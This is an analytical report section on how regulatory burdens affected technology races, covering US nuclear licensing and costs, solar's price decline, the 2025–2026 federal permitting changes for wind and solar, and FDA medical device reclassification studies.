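### Orders, cancellations and Three Mile Island

American utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) reports that the nuclear regulator's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. A federal court then ordered the regulator to study the environmental effects of every plant, which added about two years to pending decisions.

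Utilities kept ordering reactors despite the longer waits, with a record of about 40 orders in 1973. Orders collapsed straight afterwards, and utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains much of this. Demand had been growing by about 7% a year, and utilities had ordered plants expecting that growth to continue. After the oil crisis of 1973, it dropped to less than half that rate. Interest rates also rose, which raises the cost of any plant that takes many years to build. Utilities cancelled coal plants in the same period, even though these did not need a nuclear licence.

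American utilities had placed their last reactor orders in 1978, before part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The accident is often blamed for ending the orders, but it mattered more for plants already under construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences until February 1980 and tightened its requirements on operators, training and emergency planning. At Beaver Valley, also in Pennsylvania, the first reactor received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit. The second received its licence in 1987, thirteen years after its permit.

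The 1989 process was meant to prevent such waits. The NRC has issued combined licences under it for 14 reactors at the eight sites, but only two have started up, Vogtle 3 in 2023 and Vogtle 4 in 2024, both in Georgia. They cost about $35 billion, including financing, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. The owners of two more, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Nobody seriously began building the other ten, mainly because natural gas had become so cheap.

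In twelve of fourteen cases, a company had the government's permission and still didn't finish a reactor. At that stage, the wait for a licence was clearly not the main obstacle. Safety rules may still have mattered, because they affect construction costs as well as the wait for approval.

### Coal and gas took nuclear's place

Utilities built coal plants in place of reactors. Coal's share of American electricity rose from about 46% in 1973 to more than half in the 1980s. A 1978 federal law contributed to the rise by barring most new power plants from burning oil or gas, which officials feared would run out. Congress repealed the ban in 1987. Gas plants then became cheaper and more efficient, and by the late 1990s utilities and independent companies were building little else.

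Solar and wind together supplied less than 1% of American electricity until 2008. In the mid-1970s a solar panel cost around $100 per watt in today's money, several hundred times its recent price. If regulators had made reactors easier to build in 1975, the extra reactors would have replaced coal plants. Solar was not yet a competitor, so the regulatory burden on nuclear power can't have decided a race between them at that time.

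Political opposition to nuclear power probably helped solar, but through subsidies rather than the NRC's rules. In 2000 a German government that included the Green party agreed to phase out the country's reactors and introduced generous guaranteed prices for solar power. Those prices created much of the early world market for panels.

### How much of the cost of reactors comes from regulation

Reactor costs had risen steeply before Three Mile Island. Charles Komanoff, in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), found that the cost of building American nuclear capacity rose by 142% after inflation between 1971 and 1978, while the cost of coal capacity rose by 68%. Coal is a rough control, because builders of both kinds of plant paid the same wages and bought much the same steel. If everything that raised coal costs raised nuclear costs equally, causes specific to nuclear added a further 44%.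 The true figure was probably higher, because part of coal's increase came from expensive pollution controls that coal plants had to add in those years. The nuclear-specific increase also had causes other than regulation, such as the industry's move to much larger reactors before it had run the smaller ones for long.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) made the broadest comparison between countries, collecting construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1960s started at under $1,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while those finished after Three Mile Island cost from $1,800 to $11,000. French costs rose much more slowly, and South Korean costs fell by about half over nearly four decades. Reactor costs therefore don't have to rise over time, and they depend heavily on national conditions, including regulation.

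Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) disputed this reading. The Korean figures came from the industry, without an independent audit, and the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. Leaving out interest makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, but it also hides the cost of delay, one of the main costs that a heavy review burden adds.

South Korea differed from the United States in more than its regulator. One state-owned utility repeatedly ordered the same few designs from the same suppliers, whereas dozens of American utilities each had plants built to their own specifications. In 2012 and 2013, Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, so some of the savings may have come from weak checking.

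Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs of American nuclear plants and found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary site buildings, rather than from reactor equipment. Safety rules explained part of the rise, but falling productivity on building sites was also important. These causes are hard to separate because when a rule changes halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw plans and workers have to wait or redo finished work. These effects appear in the accounts as engineering and supervision costs and low productivity.

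Vogtle's problems also had both regulatory and industrial causes. In 2009 the NRC began requiring new designs to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, had to revise the building around it. But the builders also started with incomplete plans and inexperienced suppliers, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. The French reactor at Flamanville, under a different regulator, started up twelve years late at about four times its original budget. Both countries had gone many years without starting to build a reactor, so both projects probably suffered from a loss of skill.

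On this evidence, regulation was probably a major cause of the American cost increases of the 1970s and 1980s, but it's unlikely to have been the only major one. Nobody has credibly estimated its share.

### Why solar became cheap

The price of solar panels fell by about 99% in four decades. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) found that research, both public and private, contributed most to the decline over the whole period, and that larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. More efficient panels accounted for almost a quarter of the decline. They concluded that policies to expand the market, such as the German subsidies, had been essential, because sales gave companies a reason to do research and build bigger factories.

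The Vogtle nuclear plant cost about $16,000 per kilowatt. If regulation accounted for half of that, which is a generous assumption, a lightly regulated Vogtle would have cost about $8,000. A large American solar farm costs about $1,500 per kilowatt but produces only about a quarter as much electricity per kilowatt as a reactor, so the comparable figure is around $5,500. Solar would still be cheaper to build for the same yearly output, though a reactor also runs at night and lasts longer. At the roughly $2,500 per kilowatt that South Korea reports, nuclear power would be much cheaper to build than solar, but the history of Vogtle suggests that lighter rules alone would not have brought American costs down to that level.

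China is another test case, because it builds reactors faster and more cheaply than the United States and its government strongly supports them. In 2024 it added about 277 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity and about 4 GW of nuclear. Solar generates less electricity per gigawatt of capacity, but the new solar should still produce roughly ten times as much as the new reactors.

Uneven oversight may still have contributed to solar's success by letting its manufacturers learn faster. A panel manufacturer can change its design every few months and see how the new version sells, while a reactor company needs years to certify a design and then about a decade to build one and learn from it. Lighter review would shorten the reactor cycle, but the size of a reactor would keep it long. The world has built several hundred commercial reactors and billions of solar panels, so panel manufacturers have had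 far more production experience to learn from.

### How light water beat other reactor designs

Lock-in is better documented within the nuclear industry. *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (Robin Cowan, 1990) traces the dominance of the light-water reactor largely to the US Navy. Engineers in the 1950s had several promising alternatives. Britain and France developed gas-cooled reactors, and Canada developed one that uses heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

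The US Navy wanted a compact engine for submarines. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, chose a light-water reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but replaced it after it leaked. When the government decided it needed a civilian power station quickly, partly to keep up with Britain and the Soviet Union, Rickover's team adapted a light-water design meant for an aircraft carrier, which became the 1957 plant.

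The American manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices in the 1960s and lost heavily on them. The low prices persuaded other utilities to order, and each order added to the experience with light-water reactors. American financial help and cheap enriched fuel spread the design to Europe. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

Cowan's account fits Arthur's model of lock-in well, but it doesn't prove that the world chose the wrong reactor. The other designs never received as much funding or use, so nobody knows how good they would have become. Governments that persisted with them had mixed results. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well, but Dungeness B, one of Britain's later gas-cooled stations, took 18 years to produce power.

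Oversight later reinforced this lock-in, though it did not cause it. Light-water technology had arrived first, and the regulator wrote Part 50 around it. Developers of any other kind of reactor had to apply for exemptions from rules that made no sense for their designs, as NRC (2026) acknowledges. This made it harder for other reactors to catch up.

### Nuclear review becomes lighter

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set fixed deadlines. The NRC describes the deadlines as no more than 12 or 18 months, depending on the type of application, with 18 months for a new reactor. Congress had already started in this direction with laws in 2019 and 2024. NRC's *Licensing efficiencies* reports that the 2024 law cut the hourly fee for developers of advanced reactors to $148, less than half the standard rate.

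In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, its first new set of reactor licensing rules since 1989. The rules apply to any reactor technology, so a developer that uses them no longer needs exemptions from light-water requirements. They also let a developer complete licensing in stages and base more of the safety case on estimates of risk.

The agency's review of its first year under the order, NRC (2026), lists a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, permission to restart the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, and 20-year licence renewals for 18 existing reactors. The NRC finished the Kemmerer review in 18 months instead of the planned 27, though the reactor still needs an operating licence. Part 53 can't explain this improvement, because TerraPower applied in 2024 under the old rules.

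Longstreth and colleagues support many of the reforms but warn against doing too much at once. The NRC was preparing more than 25 new rules, and its staff and the companies need time to learn new procedures. They also worry that the public will lose confidence in the agency if it appears less independent.

### Solar and wind review becomes heavier

On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump told agencies to stop issuing new approvals for wind projects. On 15 July the Interior Department, which manages much of the federal land in the West, began requiring three levels of review, ending with Secretary Doug Burgum, for almost every decision about wind and solar. Career officials had previously made these decisions. The requirement covered nearly 70 kinds of permit and other action, according to Gallucci's *22GW of renewables thwarted or in limbo under Trump ‘blockade’*.

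The Interior Department's *Interior Ends Preferential Treatment for Unreliable, Subsidy-Dependent Wind and Solar Energy* (2025) presented the change as an end to favouritism. It cited the subsidies and discounts on land fees that renewables had received, and said the change would let coal and gas compete on equal terms. Subsidies belong in any comparison of the two pathways, but Congress was already cutting the tax credits, and an extra review slows a project whether or not it is subsidised.

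The Fish and Wildlife Service also shut wind and solar developers out of an online tool that shows which protected species live near a site. In August Burgum told the department to favour projects that produce the most energy per acre, which puts solar and wind at a disadvantage against nuclear, gas and coal. In September the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in rivers and wetlands, adopted a similar priority.

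These measures reached beyond federal land. A solar farm on a private field may need federal advice about an endangered species or a federal permit to cross a stream, and a developer who can't get an answer may not be able to borrow money. So although under 5% of projects need a major federal review, the government could delay far more.

Estimates of the stalled capacity differ because they count different things.

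| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 22 GW | Large wind and solar projects on public land, cancelled or held up by the July memo |
| 57 GW | Solar and wind, including offshore, at risk of delay or cancellation |
| 117 GW | Solar and batteries that still lacked at least one federal, state or local permit |

Gallucci reports the lowest figure, which is based on federal data and counts by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and the highest, which comes from the solar industry's trade association. The middle figure comes from a Charles River Associates study that the court later cited, according to Latitude Media's *A judge blocked Trump’s clean energy blockade. Are projects out of limbo?*. The 22 GW figure comes closest to measuring actual disruption. Many projects in the largest figure would have been waiting for a permit under any administration.

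By about the end of 2025, the department's Bureau of Land Management had advanced only one renewable project since the July memo, a solar farm in Nevada. *Interior bends on solar, but wind energy on public lands remains stalled* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the bureau resumed reviewing around 20 solar projects in January 2026. Wind projects remained stalled. One Wyoming wind farm, approved in the last days of the Biden administration, was still waiting for an official's signature more than a year later. Another, with 90 turbines, relocated a short distance, off federal land. An advocate at the Wilderness Society told Stevenson that developers had submitted no new solar or wind applications to the bureau since the previous summer.

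### The injunction and what followed

Nine regional groups, most of them trade associations, sued in December 2025. On 21 April 2026 Judge Denise Casper in Massachusetts blocked five federal actions, including the July memo, while the case continues. According to Holland & Hart's *Federal Court Halts Wind and Solar Permitting Freeze* (2026), a law firm's summary, the judge found that the department had given no meaningful explanation for the memo beyond citing executive orders, and had ignored developers who had invested hundreds of millions of dollars under the earlier procedures. She accepted that the department had a rational basis for considering energy per acre, but found that the law requires it to weigh other factors too.

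The injunction protects only the groups that sued and, in most cases, their members, so two similar solar farms can face different review burdens depending on which association their owners joined. On 16 June the judge refused to dismiss most of the case, and the government appealed the next day (Climate Litigation Database, *Renew Northeast v. U.S. Department of the Interior*). In a separate case brought by states, the government dropped its appeal in June, leaving in place a ruling against the original pause on wind approvals (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*).

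Winning in court has not restored the old pace. In July 2026 the Bureau of Land Management began studying another Nevada solar farm, with a final decision possible by June 2028 (Stevenson, 2026, *BLM advances solar project despite Trump's permitting squeeze*). Wind developers have also faced delays at the Defense Department, which checks whether turbines would interfere with military activities. About 400 onshore wind projects were awaiting its review in November 2026, and an official told a federal court that the department did not have enough staff (DiGangi, 2026, *Around 400 onshore wind projects await DOD action, official tells court*). An Oregon judge halted the freeze after finding that the department had probably broken its own review deadlines (Law360, *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*).

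Patteson (2026) reports in *Trump approves wind projects to win over Democrats on permitting reform* that the administration approved several wind projects in October to win Democratic votes for a permitting bill. Developers deciding whether to start a project can't count on that kind of approval, so the uncertainty remains even when permits are granted.

### What companies have built since

The totals so far show almost no sign of the reversal.

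| Source | Added in 2025 (GW) | Planned for 2026 (GW) | Net change, July 2025 to June 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale solar | 27.2 | 43.4 | +28.1 |
| Batteries | 15 | 24 | +17.9 |
| Wind | under 6 | 11.8 | +10.6 |
| Natural gas | not listed | 6.3 | +7.5 |
| Coal | not listed | not listed | −4.0 |
| Nuclear | 0 | not listed | −0.03 |

The first two columns draw on *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) by the EIA, the federal government's energy statistics agency, and the last column draws on Electrek. In the first full year after the July memo, companies added far more solar than anything else, wind additions recovered, and nuclear capacity fell very slightly. Electrek also reports that the EIA expects no new nuclear capacity by mid-2027.

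This doesn't show that the new review burden is harmless. Most of the solar and wind farms that opened in this period had their permits before July 2025. Developers were hurrying to finish because the tax credits require a project either to start construction by the summer of 2026 or to be operating by the end of 2027. That rush could hide a loss of projects further back in the queue.

Plans and cancellations should react to the memo sooner than openings do. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), written for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found that developers cancelled 4.7% of planned clean capacity in 2025, compared with 2.9% of planned fossil capacity. The difference is in the expected direction, but clean cancellations had been rising since 2022, well before the memo, and growing demand from data centres has made gas plants more attractive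 to utilities. The loss of tax credits, which began in the same month as the memo, is another explanation.

The possible loss is also moderate compared with the pace of construction. If companies never built the 22 GW stalled on public land, the country would lose about seven months of solar and wind additions at the recent rate. Losing all 57 GW would equal about a year and a half of additions. Some of those projects will presumably move to private land, as the Wyoming wind farm did.

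The period shows that a government can stop new applications on its own land within months but can't produce new reactors nearly as quickly by speeding up their review. It is too short to show whether the reversal will change which technology supplies more electricity. Solar and wind farms that would have started their permitting in late 2025 would mostly have opened in 2028 or later. Nuclear plants will take longer. Vogtle's first new reactor entered service eleven years after it received its licence, and even if TerraPower builds Kemmerer in half that time, the plant won't produce power until the 2030s.

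## Medical devices moved between review classes

Medical devices offer a longer record than the 2025 energy reversal and better comparisons, because the FDA has moved some device types to lighter review and left similar types where they were. The stem cell citation studies also used comparison groups, but they could examine only one policy in one field. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers studied dozens of device types that moved at different times.

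### Three classes and two routes to market

The FDA has regulated medical devices since 1976. It divides them into several thousand narrow types, such as soft contact lenses for daily wear, and assigns each type to one of three classes.

Class I covers low-risk products such as hospital beds. A company can usually sell one after registering its factory. Class III covers high-risk devices such as replacement heart valves. These need *premarket approval*, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials. Most Class II devices need only *clearance*, often called 510(k) after a section of the law. To get it, the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and few applications include clinical data.

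Rogers cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, in which FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for clearance and $75 million for premarket approval. The companies reported these figures themselves, and some of the money paid for trials that a careful company would have run anyway.

A device unlike anything on the market goes into Class III by default, because nobody knows its risks yet. Since 1997, makers of such devices have been able to ask for a lower class.

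### What happened when review became lighter

Between 1988 and 2015 the FDA announced, on its own initiative, that it would move 12 of the device types in the study from Class III to Class II. They included daily-wear contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography machines. In 1996 and 1998 it moved about 120 types from Class II to Class I.

For each device type that moved, Rogers compared the change after the move with the change over the same years in types that had not moved. If patents rose by 15 a year in the type that moved and by 5 in the others, the estimated effect would be 10 patents a year. The result depends on the comparison group, so Rogers used three: types with similar past activity that never moved, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved later.

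The table uses the first group, which Rogers prefers. All figures are per device type per year, and the ranges are calculated from Rogers's standard errors.

| Move | Outcome | Average before | Estimated change | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III to II | Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 1.7 to 21.5 |
| III to II | New products submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| III to II | Companies submitting their first device | 0.07 | +0.42 | 0.24 to 0.60 |
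| III to II | Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.6 to 5.3 |
| III to II | Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 |
| II to I | Patents | 16.5 | +10.4 | −4.1 to 24.8 |
| II to I | New companies patenting | 7.5 | +5.4 | 1.5 to 9.2 |
| II to I | Reported hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.8 | −3.3 to −0.2 |
| II to I | Reported deaths | 0.21 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

Moving devices from Class III to Class II roughly quadrupled the number of new products, and this estimate barely changes with the comparison group. The effect on patents is less certain. It doubles to about 24 a year with either of the other comparison groups, and falls to about 8 when Rogers counts only patents that clearly describe a device.

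The number of new products jumped as soon as the rules changed, while patents rose gradually over several years. Rogers suggests that some companies had finished products waiting, or were already selling them in Europe, where the rules were looser. The heavier review had apparently kept existing devices off the American market and discouraged research.

Companies with little FDA experience responded most. The least experienced quarter increased their product submissions by about 850%, from a very low base, and the most experienced quarter by about 50%. Some of the inexperienced companies might have been subsidiaries that large companies set up to limit their legal risk, so Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary.

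### Injuries and lawsuits

Rogers concludes that severe injuries did not increase after devices moved from Class III to Class II. This is a generous reading of the table, because reported hospitalisations rose and the estimate for deaths also shows an increase, though it is less precise. More people were probably using the devices, so the risk to each patient may have stayed the same. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to insurance claims, too few to calculate injuries per procedure.

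Injuries fell after devices moved from Class II to Class I. The estimated declines are larger than the starting averages because reports were rising for the comparison device types. Part of that rise occurred because the FDA's database began to include more reports in 1996. Reports from people other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change did not affect, also fell.

Rogers's main explanation is that companies feared lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave manufacturers some protection against injury claims, but makers of Class I devices had no such protection. The moves of 1996 and 1998 therefore removed the burden of clearance but increased manufacturers' exposure to lawsuits.

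In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. Most had no such protection to lose, which helps separate the effect of lighter review from the effect of losing protection. Rogers found no clear change in injuries. Within two years, the move had added about five new patenting companies a year per device type, compared with about one after the earlier moves. This suggests that the table understates the effect of lighter review alone on devices moved to Class I.

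### Did the FDA choose types that were about to grow?

The FDA does not choose at random which device types to move to lighter review. If it chooses types that are already safe, or types that companies are already actively developing, they could do well afterwards even if lighter review made no difference.

Rogers accepts that the device types the FDA chose were safer than others in their class. In 1996 the FDA ranked Class II types partly by past deaths and injuries, and in 1998 it looked for types with no recent reported deaths. The results therefore apply to the lower-risk types within each class and don't show what would happen if the FDA moved every heart valve to Class II.

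Growth is the more serious problem for the patent and product estimates. Rogers answers that activity in the chosen types had followed the same path as in the comparison types for a decade before the moves. The timing of the moves also seems to have depended mostly on procedure. The FDA took about ten years to move daily-wear lenses because key evidence was in companies' confidential applications. It moved a type of artificial blood vessel because a 1997 law required it to settle the status of old Class III devices.

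Rogers also excluded 17 types that moved after companies or trade groups had petitioned the FDA. In those types, patents jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large. One would expect this if companies ask for lighter review when they already have something to sell, so the objection is right about these types.

It may also be partly right about the remaining 12. One of them, a blood test for the drug tacrolimus, moved because the FDA wanted to treat it like a similar test whose makers had petitioned. Another, digital mammography, was already replacing film when the FDA announced the device's move in 2010. Similar trends before the moves can't show what officials expected to happen next. With only 12 types, one or two such cases could affect the average.

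Still, growth that was coming anyway would probably not have produced a sudden jump in new products in the year the rules changed. Some companies may have held products back until then, since the FDA usually announced these moves about two years ahead. But that would have caused only a brief surge, and the higher rate lasted.

### The longer wait for the first device

Review burdens can also differ between the first device of a type and later ones. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), Ariel Dora Stern examined 847 devices that received premarket approval from applications filed between 1977 and 2007. The first device of a type spent 7.2 months longer under review than the next one submitted after its approval, with a 95% range of about 4.6 to 9.8 months. This is the one-third difference that Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite.

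Drugs showed the opposite pattern. A drug's review took about 2% longer for each later place in the order of application. Drug companies know fairly well which trials the FDA expects, whereas devices vary so much that the agency often has to work out its requirements during the first review.

Ariel Dora Stern tested whether unfamiliar technology caused the delay using heart devices that the FDA had classed as a new type even though it had already approved something with the same function. One example is a defibrillator with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Being first in an official type still added 5.3 months to approval, while being first with a function had no measurable effect. However, the estimate for function ranges from about 12 months shorter to 10 months longer, so unfamiliar technology could still matter a great deal.

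The evidence on written guidance is more direct. After the FDA published its requirements for four groups of heart devices, reviews became 6.1 months shorter, with a range of about 4.4 to 7.8 months. But only 15 applications came after the guidance, and the data include only approved devices. They therefore leave out applications still under review when the data ended, which would make the later reviews look faster than they were.

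The extra wait costs money, and small companies can least afford it. Ariel Dora Stern estimates that tying up capital for 7.2 months adds up to about 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Among heart devices, small independent companies made between 7% and 17% of the first devices and between 14% and 23% of later ones, depending on the definition used. Their share of first devices was lower under all three definitions, as expected, but none of the differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. Small companies that tried to go first and ran out of money would also be missing from the data, so a lower share could reflect either failed attempts or decisions to wait.

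The delay seldom makes a company lose first place. The first device was the only one on the market for an average of 3.8 years. In the simple race model, a rival that needs 3.8 years on average has about a 15% chance of arriving in any given 7.2 months. Rathi (2023) found a median gap of 25.6 months between the first and second approvals in a device class, but a quarter of the gaps were under six months. In those cases, an extra seven months could easily have changed the order.

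### Whether a rival type lost its lead

Both studies measure activity within a type of device. Rogers counts patents, products and companies in the types that moved, and Ariel Dora Stern compares makers of the same type. Lighter review attracts companies to a technology, but those companies may be new to the field or may have left a rival technology. Only a move from a rival technology would suggest that uneven oversight helps one pathway at another's expense. Rogers also studied well-established device types, so those results concern improvements to existing technology rather than the arrival of something radically new.

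Rogers checked whether closely related types lost activity after a move from Class III to Class II and reports no such effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter. Related types had been gaining about 0.38 new products a year. The estimated change was −0.06, with a range of −0.5 to 0.4, so the rate could have fallen to zero or doubled. Patents in related types fell by an estimated 2.4 a year relative to comparison types, with a range of −5.5 to 0.7, which if anything suggests diversion.

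Contact lenses come closest to a competition between rival types. In 1994 the FDA announced that daily-wear soft lenses would move to Class II, but it left extended-wear lenses, which are worn overnight, in Class III. Rogers credits the move with a breakthrough that led to a patent worth $930 million and the rise of the Acuvue brand, although Acuvue lenses had been on sale since the late 1980s. Daily-wear lenses also had a medical advantage. In 1989 the FDA had asked manufacturers to cut the longest recommended wear for extended-wear lenses from 30 days to seven because of eye infections. Even if daily-wear lenses extended their lead after 1994, the lighter review would be only one possible reason.

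The classes may also favour old designs over new ones. A company that changes a Class II device too much can no longer claim that it is equivalent to an existing one, and may need premarket approval. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a blog post about an earlier version of Rogers's study, argues that manufacturers therefore often avoid the latest technology, even where it would be safer and cheaper. If so, clearing devices by their similarity to existing ones protects whichever design arrived first, much as the old nuclear rules disadvantaged reactors that did not use light water. Neither device study measures how often this happens.

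Heavier review can also help a technology, because doctors and patients learn more about what works. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares medical device markets in the United States and the European Union, which required less testing. It finds signs that the stricter American requirements produced useful information. In its model, the American requirements were close to the best level for companies and patients combined, while Europe would have gained from more testing. A company that reaches the market later but with better evidence may therefore still see its device used more widely.

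Europe began applying stricter rules in 2021. This change could eventually provide the reverse of Rogers's test, but the evidence so far is weaker. The 2026 review *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* says that, until recently, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. It describes a new economic model in which three extra years of patent-like protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and it estimates the effect of compensating for lost patent time, not how much innovation Europe has lost.

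## When uneven oversight decided the outcome and when it did not

The device studies found that lighter review attracts new products, but they could not show whether a rival technology fell behind. Histories of particular races cover rivals directly, but each race has a single outcome and several possible causes.

The table applies the five questions to ten races. Uneven oversight is *decisive* if equal review would probably have changed who arrived first. It is *contributory* if it helped the winner but other causes mattered at least as much, and *minor* if it made little difference.

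| Race and milestone | Difference in burden | Response of the restricted side | First arrival | Strongest other explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: copied or synthetic gene, laboratory proof | Special laboratory for human DNA, none for synthetic | Brief attempts abroad | Synthetic, 1978 | Genentech's commercial focus | Contributory |
| Gene therapy: retrovirus or AAV, approval | Three-month American halt for retroviruses in blood stem cells | Redesigned the vectors | AAV, 2012 | Retroviruses caused leukaemia | Minor |
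| CAR-T made in the body: China or the West, first data | Hospital committees or a full application | Moved trials to China and Australia | China | Lower costs, faster enrolment | Contributory |
| Stem cells: embryonic or iPS, first patient | No federal money for newer embryonic lines | Found donors, state money and foreign partners | Embryonic, 2010 | Nine-year head start | Minor |
| Stem cells: embryonic or iPS, approval | Larger controlled trial or Japan's conditional route | Began the larger trial | iPS, 2026 | Japan's investment in iPS cells | Decisive |
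| Human development past day 14: embryos or models | Embryo work had to stop | Stopped at day 12 or 13 | Models, 2020 | Embryos are hard to grow | Decisive |
| American power: nuclear or coal, large-scale use | Long licensing, changing safety rules | Cancelled over 100 reactors | Coal | Weaker demand, high interest rates | Contributory |
| American power: nuclear or solar and wind, large-scale use | Federal licence or mostly local permits | Built few reactors | Solar and wind ahead by 2026 | Mass production of panels | Minor |
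| The same race after the 2025 reversal | Extra federal review for solar and wind | Sued, left federal land, hurried to finish | Too early to tell | Expiring tax credits | Unknown |
| Medical devices: reclassified or related types, new products | Premarket approval or clearance | Held products back or sold them in Europe | No clear loss for related types | FDA may have chosen growing types | Unknown |

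In both cases where oversight decided the outcome, the rule directly controlled the milestone. The 14-day limit forbade the experiment that would have let embryos reach the milestone first, and a regulator that accepts smaller trials tends to approve treatments sooner. Large-scale use also depends on costs and customers, and no burden clearly decided which technology reached it first.

The size of an oversight burden is a poor guide to its effect on which technology arrives first. The 14-day limit barely restricted embryo researchers for three decades, then decided the order of arrival within a few years of becoming a real constraint. Reactors faced a heavy burden throughout, but its effect was hard to separate from that of their other problems. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attempted to separate them for the containment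 building, the airtight structure around a reactor. It attributed about 30% of the building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work on site. But the direct costs it studied made up only 3–4% of the cost of a plant, so the figure may not hold for the rest.

### Conditions that make a burden matter

Five conditions seem to increase a burden's effect, though each has a case that fits it badly.

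Uneven oversight should matter more when the rival technologies are close substitutes. Insulin is the clearest example, because patients receive the same hormone however the gene was made. But a technology can also reach a particular milestone first without being able to replace its rival. Embryo models are much poorer substitutes, since scientists still need real embryos to check them, yet the 14-day limit gave them the lead because they had to match embryos only in showing development beyond day 14.

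The race model also predicts that burdens matter most in close races. Embryo research fits this prediction, because monkey embryos reached about day 20 only a year before human models showed a similar stage. Insulin fits less well, because Harvard was probably only weeks or months behind Genentech but would probably still have lost under lighter rules.

It is also hard to judge at the time how close a race is. In 1977, the president of Cetus, an older biotechnology company, predicted that genetically engineered insulin was at least five years away, according to Stern. Genentech made it the following year. An official who trusted that forecast would have expected a one-year delay to do little harm.

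A rule helps a rival technology most when its wording does not cover it at all. British embryo law helped embryo models in this way, because it covered only embryos that come from an egg. Lentiviral vectors are harder to fit to this pattern, because they succeeded even though they belong to the class of vectors that the FDA halted in 2003. The halt was short, and lentiviral vectors did much to solve the problem that had caused it.

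Restrictions should also matter more when researchers have few places to go. Many countries adopted the 14-day limit in laws or guidelines, so it was hard to avoid by moving abroad. American stem cell scientists had far more options in 2001, yet their output at first fell well below the expected level. Furman and colleagues found that elite universities and scientists with foreign partners led the recovery, so relocating evidently takes time and contacts that a less prominent laboratory may not have.

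Lock-in, the last condition, could make a brief advantage permanent. Cowan's account of the light-water reactor shows how long an early lead can last, but that lead came mainly from the US Navy. None of the cases clearly shows uneven oversight creating a lead that lock-in then preserved. The closest is the continued use of the embryonic stem cell lines eligible for federal money in 2001, but those lines had a head start anyway.

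Insulin shows how quickly a winning method can be replaced. Chance and Frank explain that Lilly first made insulin's two chains separately, partly because the genes were available and its chemists knew how to join the chains. Making them separately was also an added safeguard in the early years of gene splicing, because the bacteria produced only inactive proteins. In April 1986, less than four years after approving the original product, American regulators approved insulin made by the simpler proinsulin route. Lilly could change methods easily because the finished hormone was the same. When two methods are close substitutes, uneven oversight can more easily decide which arrives first, but the result can also be easier to reverse.

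### Three outcomes that people confuse

When people say that regulation made a technology lose its lead, they may mean that a different technology arrived first, that the same technology arrived first in another country, or that it arrived later in a safer form. These outcomes have different implications for policy.

Embryo models are the best example of uneven oversight changing which technology arrived first. Japan's approval route contributed more than the cells themselves to the first approval of an iPS treatment, so oversight there largely affected which country came first rather than which technology did.

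China's early gene therapy approval and its lead in CAR-T therapy made inside the body are also wins for a country. Nuclear power may be another. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that reactor construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Chinese reactors typically take five to six years to build, about half as long as American or French reactors take.

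Liu and colleagues attribute China's advantage mainly to its decision to make reactor parts at home, some of which cost half as much as imports, and to cheap state loans and stable regulation, rather than to lighter review. China also adopted more advanced safety features after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Its companies may have benefited more from predictable rules than from lenient ones. The size of China's advantage is uncertain because, as Eash-Gates and colleagues noted in 2020, independently verified costs from China were largely missing.

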